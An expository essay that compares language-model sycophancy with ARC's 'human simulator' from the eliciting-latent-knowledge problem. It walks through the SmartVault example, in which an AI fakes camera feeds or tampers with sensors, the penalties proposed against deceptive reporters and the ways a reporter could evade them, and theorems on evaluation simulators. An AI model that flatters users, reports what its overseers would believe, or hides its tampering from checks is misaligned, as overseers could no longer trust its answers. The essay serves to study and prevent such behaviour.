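# Where the analogy between language-model sycophancy and the human simulator breaks down

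## The human simulator, sycophancy and the claim that they are alike

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's habit of matching its user's views, conceding to the user or flattering them in ways that make its answers less accurate or its judgement less sound. For example, a chatbot that would otherwise have named Canberra as the capital of Australia agrees with a user who says it is Sydney. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described the human simulator in 2021. This hypothetical system answers questions with what a human would believe, even when it has better information.

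Sycophancy and the human simulator look alike, and people who worry about future AI have a reason to hope that the likeness is real. Researchers can already measure sycophancy in widely used products, while the human simulator comes from a thought experiment about machines that know far more than the people who check them. If sycophancy is a small present-day case of the human simulator, then whatever fixes it is evidence about how to get honest answers from such machines, but otherwise the fix may be no evidence at all.

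### How an assistant learns from human judgement

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict how passages continue, using an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions well. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then collect preference comparisons, in which people read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they like best. Developers use these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that scored well. The stages from preference comparisons to reinforcement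 learning are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Recipes vary, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and some developers have another AI make some of the comparisons.

A rater is anyone whose judgement of a model's answers helps to train it. A user is the person the model is talking to. These are often different people. For example, a crowd-worker might compare answers during training, and a student might later ask the finished assistant about an essay. But a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is also a rater if the company trains on the clicks.

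Pretraining does not reward truth as such. Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates this with the question of what happens if you break a mirror. A crude model answers that the mirror is broken. A more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because passages that begin this way tend to end that way. Alexander supposes that the same model would call the bad luck a superstition if asked directly. Developers can train the superstition out by marking answers right or wrong, but the marks reflect what the person marking believes.

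### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, in which an AI guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners see the room only through a camera. An AI that searches for plans whose footage will look good may find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must have worked out what is happening in the room, so in some sense it knows something the owners don't. The owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on questions whose answers they are sure of, and must hope that it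 also answers other questions honestly.

In this set-up, the predictor is the model that forecasts what the sensors will show, and the reporter is an added component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer human questions. ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own knowledge into human terms. It fears that the reporter will be a human simulator, which answers with what a human would believe after seeing the available observations. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that the direct translator gives what the human *should* believe and the human simulator gives what the human *would* believe.

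The labeler is the person who answers the training questions from limited observations. When the labeler is right, the two reporters give identical answers, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. The human simulator also copies the labeler's mistakes, and it scores better than the other reporter on those questions.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, widen the idea to an evaluation simulator, an agent that answers with the best guess of whatever mechanism evaluates it, human or not. They also give honesty an exact definition. Suppose the question is about some quantity $Y$, and the agent observes $o_A$. Its answer $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

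$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid o_A) \ge \Pr_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid o_A),$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. A truthful answer is one that is in fact correct, so a misinformed agent can be honest and wrong. The evaluation simulator's answer is instead the value that is most probable given what the *evaluator* observes. This matters for sycophancy as well, because a user's opinion is sometimes decent evidence. A model that changes its answer because the user has given it good grounds to do so has been honest throughout.

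### Two definitions of sycophancy

The standard paper on sycophancy, by Sharma and colleagues, defines the term in two ways. Its abstract refers to feedback that encourages responses which "match user beliefs over truthful ones". This is belief-prediction, which means answering with what a particular person would believe. Its background section applies the term to cases "where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways". This is approval-prediction, which means answering with what a particular person would rate highly, whether or not that person believes it.

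Predicting what a person believes and predicting what she will approve of usually lead to the same answer, since people tend to like hearing that they are right. But the two can differ. If a student suspects that her essay is weak but badly wants to hear that it is good, a model that predicts her belief calls the essay weak, while a model that predicts her approval praises it. If an engineer has made an arithmetic slip and would be grateful to anyone who caught it, the model that predicts approval corrects the slip and the model that predicts belief repeats it.

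Later writers have used the word in both narrower and broader senses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to align with what the user states or implies to be true, often at the expense of truthfulness. Cheng (2025) studies assistants that tell people what they implicitly want to hear, and notes that this can conflict with the older notion. For example, if a user confesses to having treated a friend badly and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters the user but contradicts what they said. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, drop the requirement of a factual error. They count an answer as sycophantic when the user gives some cue to a belief, preference or self-image, the model shifts towards it, and the shift weakens the answer's grounding, scrutiny or due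 correction. Warmth alone does not meet the last condition.

Researchers can test for sycophancy in several ways, whichever definition they prefer. The opinion-flip test asks the same question with opposite user opinions attached and checks whether the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, asked for feedback on the same poem, once as a user who really liked it and once as a user who really disliked it. Another test compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral prompt, which contains no user opinion or pressure, and treats the neutral answer as a stand-in for what the model believes. The stand-in is imperfect, since Alexander's mirror question was neutral and the model still didn't give its best answer. Where the questions have settled answers, experimenters can also use an answer key, even if no user or rater knows the answers.

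### Why the two look alike

The argument that sycophancy resembles the human simulator starts with cases where a model apparently has the right answer but gives a wrong one. In the experiments of *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), models judged plainly false statements correctly when the prompt included no opinion, but tended to reverse themselves when it showed a user agreeing with the falsehood. Similarly, a reporter may answer that the diamond is safe even though its predictor has registered that the diamond is gone. In both cases, the output matches a person's view instead of the better answer that was available.

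Training can also reward both the human simulator and sycophancy. A labeler who mistakes a fake diamond for a real one rewards the human simulator and penalises the direct translator. Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's error over one that corrected it. In both cases the reward depends on somebody's judgement, so a model that has learned to predict that judgement will do at least as well in training as one that has learned the facts.

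This second argument covers less of sycophancy than it seems to. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured open models at every available stage and found that each base model already deferred to claims in its prompt, before any human had rated anything. Part of sycophancy therefore arises without a rater. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects, however, was largely absent from base models and present in every model that had gone through the later stages. A base model does simulate humans, because it has learned to predict what people write, but it simulates the author of the next line, while the ELK worry is about simulating the person who will judge the answer.

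### Who draws the link

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) came close to connecting sycophancy and the human simulator by name. It appeared in September 2021, three months before the ELK report, which Cotra co-wrote. Cotra describes an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help, and others are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and they interview very well because the child can judge only by outward behaviour. A Sycophant model single-mindedly pursues human approval, and Cotra warns that it may "directly edit whatever cameras or sensors we use", which is very close to the SmartVault example in the ELK report. Sharma and colleagues credit the essay, along with one later paper, for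 the approval definition of sycophancy, so sycophancy and the human simulator share some ancestry.

Cotra's Sycophant and the human simulator are less alike than the shared camera suggests. The Sycophant acts on the world, whereas the human simulator only answers questions. In the SmartVault, the tampering comes from the search for plans that look good, and the reporter's fault is that its answers leave the tampering out. Cotra's term "Sycophant" also covers more than seeking approval. One of her Sycophants is an adult who will always do exactly what an eight-year-old would have done, which is much closer to predicting beliefs. The word therefore already had both meanings two years before the standard paper gave its two definitions.

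Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay starts with ELK and ends with an example of flattery. A trainer marks a long list of answers true or false and gets one wrong. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the marks, but the rule "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" fits every one. The trainer then asks a model that has learned the second rule for an important superintelligent insight. It answers that all problems are caused by the trainer's outgroup, meaning the people on the other side of whatever social divide the trainer cares about, and the trainer is delighted. The model works out what the human is most likely to believe and doesn't aim to please, but its answer would pass for sycophancy, partly because the trainer and the user are the same person here.

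The joke works because what the human believes and what the human approves of are the same in it, and the essay's wording shifts between the two. Alexander variously describes the bad reporter as giving what a human would think, what the human expected to hear, and what humans want to hear. Cotra makes a similar shift in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, saying that training on the truth "according to what a human thinks is the truth" yields models able to supply "what the humans wanted to hear". The difference between belief and approval hardly matters for a question about broken mirrors, but it determines the answer given to the student with the weak essay.

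An older post by Christiano, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, distinguishes two worries about an AI trained on questions people can answer. The narrower worry is that it will learn to "predict how a human would answer questions", a policy later named the "human simulator". The wider worry is that it will learn to "game the loss function", which means producing whatever lowers the error score used in training, however the developers compute it. Approval-seeking sycophancy looks more like this wider policy.

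*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) brought the ELK worry closer to experiment. In this OpenAI study, the researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman system. They warn that such a system "might simply imitate the weak supervisor". The supervisor here is a rater, so a model could copy its raters' errors and still contradict every user.

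### Where they may differ

In their plainest forms the two ideas compare as follows.

| | Human simulator | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose view the answer matches | A labeler with limited observations | The user in the conversation |
| How the model learns that view | By working out what a human would conclude from the observations | Mostly from the conversation itself: a stated opinion, an objection, a hint |
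| What training rewards | Agreement with the labeler's answer | A high score from raters or a preference model |
| Who can check the answer | Nobody, on the questions that matter most | Often anyone with an answer key; on matters of taste or advice, perhaps nobody |

The table shows three recurring differences. First, a sycophantic model may be predicting what a person will rate highly, whereas the human simulator by definition predicts what a person would believe is true. Second, a sycophantic model responds to a user who is present and has usually just expressed an opinion, while the human simulator has to reconstruct the opinion of an absent and somewhat idealised labeler. Third, somebody knows the correct answers in many sycophancy experiments, but ELK is about questions whose answers no human knows. A developer could train a chatbot to stop agreeing that Sydney is Australia's capital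 by rewarding "Canberra", but wouldn't know which answer to reward in the vault example.

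## The SmartVault reporter that predicts what a labeler would believe

Nobody has built a human simulator, so any comparison with a real chatbot depends on the mechanism ARC described. That mechanism is more specific than "answers with what a human would believe" suggests, and the simulated human changes considerably during ARC's argument.

### From the camera to the reporter

In the SmartVault example from Christiano and colleagues, a predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these forecast videos, and developers train another model to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast this model rates highest. Because people judge the footage without needing to understand the actions, the system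 will choose a faked feed as readily as a real defence if the forecast footage is the same.

More cameras would help, but ARC doesn't want to rely on them. Even a human guard who walks over to the vault counts as one more sensor. In the worst case ARC considers, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the inspection report itself.

So the owners add a reporter. In ARC's simplest design, it is a second output on the predictor's network and shares the part of the computation that infers what is happening. To train it, the owners need questions they can answer confidently, so they have a weak AI run the vault, because people can follow everything it does. The weak AI sometimes tries to tamper, but too crudely to fool anyone.

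### Two models of the same room

To argue about what a reporter might learn, ARC has to assume something about how the predictor works inside. It assumes a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows lead into it. One variable might stand for whether the diamond is in the room and another for the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the action sequence at their known values, computes how probable the various settings of the remaining variables are, and uses those probabilities to forecast the second part of the video. If it forecasts a normal-looking room because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in those probabilities.

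The labeler also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. She sees both parts of the video and the action sequence, infers how likely different values of her variables are, and answers using the variables the question is about.

ARC doesn't believe that real networks or people reason this neatly. It looks for a single conceivable case in which a training strategy fails, because it thinks a strategy that fails on a tidy predictor is unlikely to work on a messy one. The thought experiment therefore shows that this kind of training could produce a human simulator, but doesn't estimate how often it would.

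The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the labeler's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the labeler has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond and sets the labeler's variable to match. Then it answers the question as she would if she knew her variables had those values.

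The human simulator uses much less information from the predictor, only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the forecast of the second part. It makes the inferences the labeler would make from these and answers with the result. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has inferred about robbers and cameras.

Christiano and colleagues also give a version precise enough to write as code. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and people can see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. They have learned to think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. When asked whether that object is at some location, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the histories that contain the pattern there. The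 human simulator turns each history into cell counts, runs human inference on the counts, and reports the probability a person would then give to the object being there.

### A faked camera feed in numbers

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two reporters can be. Before any video, a labeler gives a probability of 0.95 to the diamond being safe, 0.04 to a theft that the camera would show, and 0.01 to a theft with a faked camera feed. The video then shows the diamond on its pedestal. A safe diamond and a faked feed would both produce that video, and a visible theft would not, so by Bayes' rule her belief that the diamond is safe becomes

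$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1} = \frac{0.95}{0.96} \approx 0.99.$$

The predictor has inferred that the action sequence will fake the feed. It assigns only a 0.02 probability to the diamond being safe, to account for the small chance that the robber leaves without it. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the direct translator answers 0.02, or "no", while the human simulator answers 0.99, or "yes".

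| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quiet night | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A clumsy theft in front of the camera | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A theft behind a faked feed | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

The quiet night and the faked feed look the same on video. If the labeler also can't interpret the action sequence, the human simulator must give the same answer in both cases.

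This matters because the reporter's answers help choose the vault's plans. Suppose one plan defends the diamond and succeeds nine times out of ten, and the video shows the empty pedestal when it fails. Another plan fakes the video every time. A direct translator rates the real defence at about 0.9 and the fake at 0.02. A human simulator rates the real defence at about 0.89, because the failures are visible, and the fake at 0.99, so a search that uses its ratings picks the fake. According to an answer under the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much their overseers like the actions they propose. If the overseers know everything the model knows, this is just RLHF. ARC wants to elicit latent knowledge for cases where they don't.

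### Why training can't tell them apart

The owners can't usefully train on the faked feed, because the labeler would mark it wrongly. They train on cases like the quiet night and the clumsy theft, on which both reporters have the same loss, or error score. The data therefore doesn't determine which reporter will result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome to a coin flip.

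Labeling mistakes break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose one faked feed slips into the training data and the labeler marks it "safe". Under a common scoring rule, a reporter's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the marked answer. The loss is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ for the direct translator and $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ for the human simulator, a difference of several hundred times. The more often such mistakes occur, the more strongly training favours the simulator.

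ARC nonetheless says little about labelers' mistakes, because it sees several workable ways to make them rare. For example, AI critics could point out how a labeler might be wrong, and developers could re-check or discard the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour. ARC also expects any method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data to tolerate some errors. If learning the translator took only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do little harm. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that others consider mistakes central to the problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that, for a sufficiently powerful system, the best way to predict the labels will always involve modelling the person who supplies them.

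### The simulated human becomes less ordinary

The natural remedy is to train on cases where the video would mislead a viewer but another person knows the truth. ARC considers several ways of collecting such data, and for each it describes a bad reporter that would still score as well as the direct translator.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand while trying to fool colleagues who are watching. The operator labels the data, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this ordinary watcher answers incorrectly here, unlike the direct translator.

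ARC replies with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, like a watcher who checks all hundred flaws every time. Suppose the action sequence contains commands that are 500 times as likely if someone is using flaw 9 to fake the feed as they are if the diamond is safe. A watcher who never thinks of flaw 9 still gives a probability of 0.99 that the diamond is safe. One who checks every flaw arrives at $0.95/(0.95 + 0.01 \times 500)$, or about 0.16, and reports tampering. This reporter is wrong about the operator's tricks only when the predictor has missed them too. The direct translator is also wrong in those cases, so the operator's labels no longer distinguish the two reporters.

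It still fails when a trick depends on something no human knows. ARC imagines a harmless-looking series of actions that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting an undiscovered fact about transistors. In the human Bayes net, those actions are no more likely with a faked feed than without one, so the answer goes back to 0.99.

ARC considers closing that gap by having AI assistants help humans extend their understanding, with techniques such as debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides for a human judge. A better-informed operator could then set traps that no unaided person would see through, which would catch a reporter confined to the original human Bayes net. Even assuming all of this works, ARC still finds a bad reporter, which does its best inference in the best human-understandable model that AI-assisted science can reach with a reasonable amount of computation. The limit on computation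 matters because ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more than training the unsafe AI would. Gradient descent may pick up useful regularities with far less computation than it takes to explain them. For example, ARC suggests that a version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. A trick that relies on the unexplained regularities would still fool this reporter.

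ARC's last proposal of this kind is to skip the science and have people adopt whichever Bayes net best predicts the videos. In the worst case, that net has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people using it could label only what the footage shows.

Christiano and colleagues keep the name "human simulator" throughout for convenience, but by the end the simulated human is not a real person. If an actual labeler has overlooked flaw 9 and thinks the diamond is safe, the idealised reporter contradicts her, whereas a sycophantic chatbot gives up a better answer because a particular user holds a worse one. The idealised reporter still withholds something the predictor has worked out, but only where no human could have corrected it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary watcher is closer to sycophancy, and a cleverly chosen set of training questions can rule it out, but not the idealised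 reporter.

### Penalties on the reporter's inner workings

ARC turned its attention from the reporter's answers to how the reporter computes them. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. ARC looked for a regulariser, an extra penalty added to the loss, that would be larger for a human simulator than for a direct translator. If both reporters answered the training questions equally well, the direct translator would then have the lower loss.

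Penalising complexity is an obvious way to discourage the human simulator, but the penalty favours the simulator once the direct translator's definitions get long enough. A human simulator has to contain an entire model of how humans understand the world, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. A direct translator needs only the definitions that connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, and these get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. A predictor that works in terms of rigid bodies might need a short definition of "person in the room", while one that works in terms of molecules, atoms or fields needs longer and longer ones. In the Game of Life example, the translator must store every cell of an object's pattern, so a large object needs a long definition, while the human account of how the object moves barely gets longer.

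ARC had more hope for a penalty on computation time. Answering even one question by human inference means reasoning over the whole human Bayes net, whereas the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has, say, ten trillion variables, even the lookup could take a lot of computation. The penalty also works only if the human inference is hard on the training questions, and it may not be. Decrypting a message, for instance, is a very hard inference problem, but neither reporter could do it, so neither would gain an advantage. ARC couldn't rule out that direct translation would be reliably faster on some clever set of questions.

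ARC also proposed penalising reporters that rely on variables from late in the predictor's computation. The video is computed at the end, so a reporter that waits for it may be predicting what the labeler will believe. The counterexample is a robber who first fakes the feed and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. When the robber tampers with the feed, the predictor can already tell that the labeler will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that saves computation by stopping once it can answer either question will immediately say "safe".

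Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which would give gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would still work. But it could memorise what its own predictor looks like and deliberately give nonsense answers with any other. It would have very little to memorise if the predictor has a short description, as the rules of physics do.

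The last of these proposals is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose an innocent-looking feature of a plan makes tampering far more likely than people realise, so that the predictor puts tampering at 49 per cent and the labeler puts it at 1 per cent. The vault's chance of actually stopping the thief is 1 per cent. The video will then show a diamond about half the time. A labeler who sees it has two equally unlikely explanations, so the human simulator reports tampering in 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 25 per cent, and almost never both together. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern, so a person looking at many answers together might notice it in the human simulator's. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for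 the correlations that would give it away, and adjusts the answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, since the adjustments might take more computation than honest answers would.

Outsiders didn't solve the problem either. ARC ran a contest in early 2022 and paid out $274,000, as Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records. Many of the 197 proposals it received were new penalties. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a direct translator distinguishes a quiet night from a faked feed and a human simulator doesn't. But a simulator can vary its answers at random. In the numerical example, it could answer "safe" about 99 times in 100 and "faked" otherwise, whatever has happened in the vault. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, but the reporter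 could pass on information in code through its choice of wording. ARC gave prizes for ideas that survived the counterexamples it had already published, so a prize did not mean that ARC thought the problem was solved.

ARC has since moved towards a more general approach. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its current plan in *Returning to ARC*. The plan is to find explanations of how a trained network produces its behaviour, use them to predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and define a better loss from those predictions. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

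### Whether the simulator seeks approval

The mechanism described so far involves no wish to please, though people often describe the human simulator as if it did. Christiano's earlier distinction between predicting how a human would answer and gaming the loss function separates prediction from pleasing. The two policies give the same answers if the loss rewards exact agreement with human labels, but they can give different answers under another loss. Suppose that raters score the answers and prefer a flat assurance to a hedged one. A reporter that predicts the labeler's belief still answers 0.99, but one that games the loss answers that the diamond is certainly safe. Christiano worried that a new loss might remove the incentive to predict human answers and leave the model free to game the new loss.

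The ELK report itself suggests such a change. To make labeling mistakes less damaging, Christiano and colleagues propose to "optimize human approval rather than exactly imitating humans". The developers would compare each answer with an alternative and penalise it only if a person judged it unambiguously worse. The change is meant to avoid penalising honest answers that differ harmlessly from what the labeler would have written. But it also means a bad reporter no longer needs to match the labeler's beliefs, and only has to avoid answers that she would confidently reject.

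*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a later forum post, argues that it is a mistake to think the human simulator wants to look good. It first considers a system with no predictor, trained directly on questions and flawless human answers. The simplest thing for this system to learn is how to work out the answers. Predicting what humans would say takes the same human-like reasoning plus an extra step, so there is no reason to expect the system to learn that instead. Similarly, if translating from an enormous predictor is complicated, it may be simpler for a reporter to reason from the video and the actions alone. Such a reporter fails on hard questions because its structure doesn't use the predictor's knowledge and it has learned only human-level reasoning. On this view its motive is irrelevant, since even a sincere desire to be truthful wouldn't help it.

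Much of the ELK report supports this reading. The Game of Life code for the human simulator extracts the observations, runs human inference and adds up probabilities. It has no term for anyone's reaction. Christiano and colleagues also discuss a reporter that borrows the predictor's existing model of human behaviour, which would simulate people more literally. They set it aside because a reporter could learn to reason like a human without such a model, and they think this case is harder to prevent.

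But "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also says the simulator tries to give "the most convincing-to-a-human answers that it can", which sounds like approval-prediction. The phrase fits best where it appears, in the discussion of penalties for inconsistency. A reporter that only reasons as a human would occasionally give inconsistent answers about tampering and safety, and a careful reviewer could catch them. A reporter that passes the review has changed its answers to make the whole set look right, so some of them are no longer what a labeler would have concluded from the video. It is predicting what will pass inspection. A penalty meant to rule out the belief-predictor may therefore leave an approval-predictor, if predicting approval takes little enough computation.

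The forum post concedes that labeling mistakes also weaken its case. The more the training answers reflect human biases, the more likely a model is to learn to predict the humans. Suppose a labeler always marks the diamond "safe" when the guard's lamp is on, whatever the video shows. A reporter that merely reasons in a human way has no reason to learn this habit, but one that predicts her answers will learn it, and so will one that games a loss based on her marks.

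Recent writers have conflated optimising for an evaluator with reporting what she would infer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on teaching models to generalise to stronger oversight, describes the danger in ELK as outputs optimised for what the evaluator can currently observe, and illustrates it with a human simulator that reports what a judge would infer from limited evidence. The two are equivalent only when the evaluator rewards exactly the answers she believes.

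## A code checker that can learn the engineer's belief or the engineer's approval

ARC's argument showed that ordinary training could produce a human simulator, but did not show when it must. Friedl and colleagues prove results of both kinds in a simplified setting, and illustrate them with an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Later the agent receives code whose faults are too subtle for her to find. As with ARC's two reporters, even flawless training verdicts don't determine whether the agent has learned to predict correctness or her verdicts.

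A developer can ask an engineer whether the code has a fault or which of several answers she prefers. The theorems assume that she reports her best guess about the code, but chat assistants learn largely from preferences.

### The diagram and the agent's beliefs

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which add two things to Bayes nets like the ones in ARC's example. First, the arrows represent causes, so the diagram also gives the probabilities that would hold if someone intervened on a variable, for instance by sending the agent deliberately deceptive code instead of the usual kind. Second, the diagram distinguishes chance variables, whose values the environment determines, from the agent's decisions and the utilities the agent tries to maximize.

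In the code example, the chance variable $Y$ is whether the code is correct, the decision $D$ is the agent's answer, and $E$ is the engineer's verdict. The reward $U$ depends on $D$ and $E$. The engineer can observe $Y$ when the code is simple, but when the fault is subtle, $Y$ is latent for her, so she has to infer it from what she can observe.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match $Y$, from honest ones, which match the agent's best guess about $Y$. To do this, they use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. They give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time and the referee follows one of their wrong calls, the decision is honest but not truthful, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has perfect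 linesmen but thinks they take bribes, and so overrules a correct call. That decision is also honest, but it is wrong because the referee has a false model of the world.

A very capable agent can't resemble the suspicious referee for long. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof assumes someone can ask the agent for its best policy in any altered environment. The questioner mixes alterations in varying proportions and notes the proportions at which the agent's decision switches. These switching points determine the causal structure and the probabilities. When the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, the errors in the recovered probabilities are proportional to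 the shortfall.

This result gives a definite meaning to the claim that the agent believes the code is faulty but answers that it is fine, even though nobody can read the agent's beliefs directly. Friedl and colleagues use it to show that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle a question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding such an agent for truthful answers therefore rewards honesty, provided that whoever gives the rewards knows the truth.

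### When the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern

The reward rule doesn't assume such knowledge. Let $y_E$ be the value of $Y$ that is most probable given what the engineer observes. Then

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = y_E, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Friedl and colleagues call even this too optimistic, because it assumes that the engineer reasons from a correct model of the world and lacks only information.

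Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it adopts a reward-maximising policy on each distribution of cases used in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

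Suppose that 90 per cent of the functions that use a certain caching routine are faulty, but the engineer passes 95 per cent of all functions that use it because the fault appears only under heavy load. An agent that recognises the routine earns 0.95 on average by answering "fine" and 0.05 by answering "fault". The agent's own best guess is "fault", so its highest-scoring answer is dishonest. The proof needs only that answers matching the evaluator's earn the reward, that a capable agent gives those answers, and that it also judges the code more accurately than the evaluator does.

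Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer can recognise the fault but records the wrong verdict one time in ten at random, answering "fault" still earns $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on average. Systematic errors can also be too rare to have it. If she passed only 30 per cent of the functions with the caching routine, the agent would still earn more by answering "fault".

Christiano and colleagues take the stricter view that a human simulator could copy any systematic error and so achieve a lower loss than the direct translator. The disagreement comes from the scoring. Their reporter gives probabilities. Under a logarithmic loss, a reporter that puts "fault" at 0.7, matching how often the engineer gives that verdict, has an average loss of 0.61, while one that honestly puts it at 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. The code checker gives a single answer, so the engineer's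 errors change which answer scores best only when they outnumber her correct verdicts in some recognisable kind of case.

The guarantee in Theorem 5.1 covers the distributions on which the agent trained. On those distributions, an agent that told the truth about everything except the caching routine would earn exactly as much reward as one that predicted the engineer's answer to every question. The theorem shows that both would give her answer on the caching routine, but it doesn't show which one training will produce.

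### When the engineer makes no mistakes in training

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong on some distribution outside it. Even then, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output an evaluation simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues define two goals, one that gives a point for the true answer and one that gives a point for matching the evaluator. The same policies are optimal for both goals while the evaluator is right, so the agent's goal can't be inferred from the rewards, even though the two goals call for opposite answers on the subtle faults.

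This conclusion is weaker than that of Theorem 5.1, because "may" doesn't specify a probability. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, such as those that are easier to learn, and developers might come to understand these biases well enough to rule the simulator out. ARC tries to rule it out with penalties on how a reporter computes its answers. Theorem 5.2 shows only that something other than rewards for behaviour has to determine which agent training produces, so these penalties could still work.

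A natural alternative is to reward honesty, which economists know how to do in some settings. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this takes the bidder's preferences as fixed and that the winner receives a real object. A deployed code checker gets no reward for its answers, so training must leave it with a goal that keeps it honest without one.

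*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims to overcome the limits of any particular evaluator by varying the quality of oversight during training and conditioning the model on that quality. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. A model that had learned how answers change as evaluators improve might extrapolate to the truth. But an ideal evaluator lies outside the training distributions, so under Theorem 5.2 the model could instead answer as the best evaluator in training would.

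Friedl and colleagues' theorems also assume that the agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables, so that "this code has a fault" refers to the same fact for both. This assumption matters more for the SmartVault than for code, because it excludes a predictor that reasons about atoms and has no variable for a diamond, a case ARC regards as a central difficulty. For sycophancy the assumption is a minor limitation, since a chatbot and its user usually mean the same thing by "the capital of Australia".

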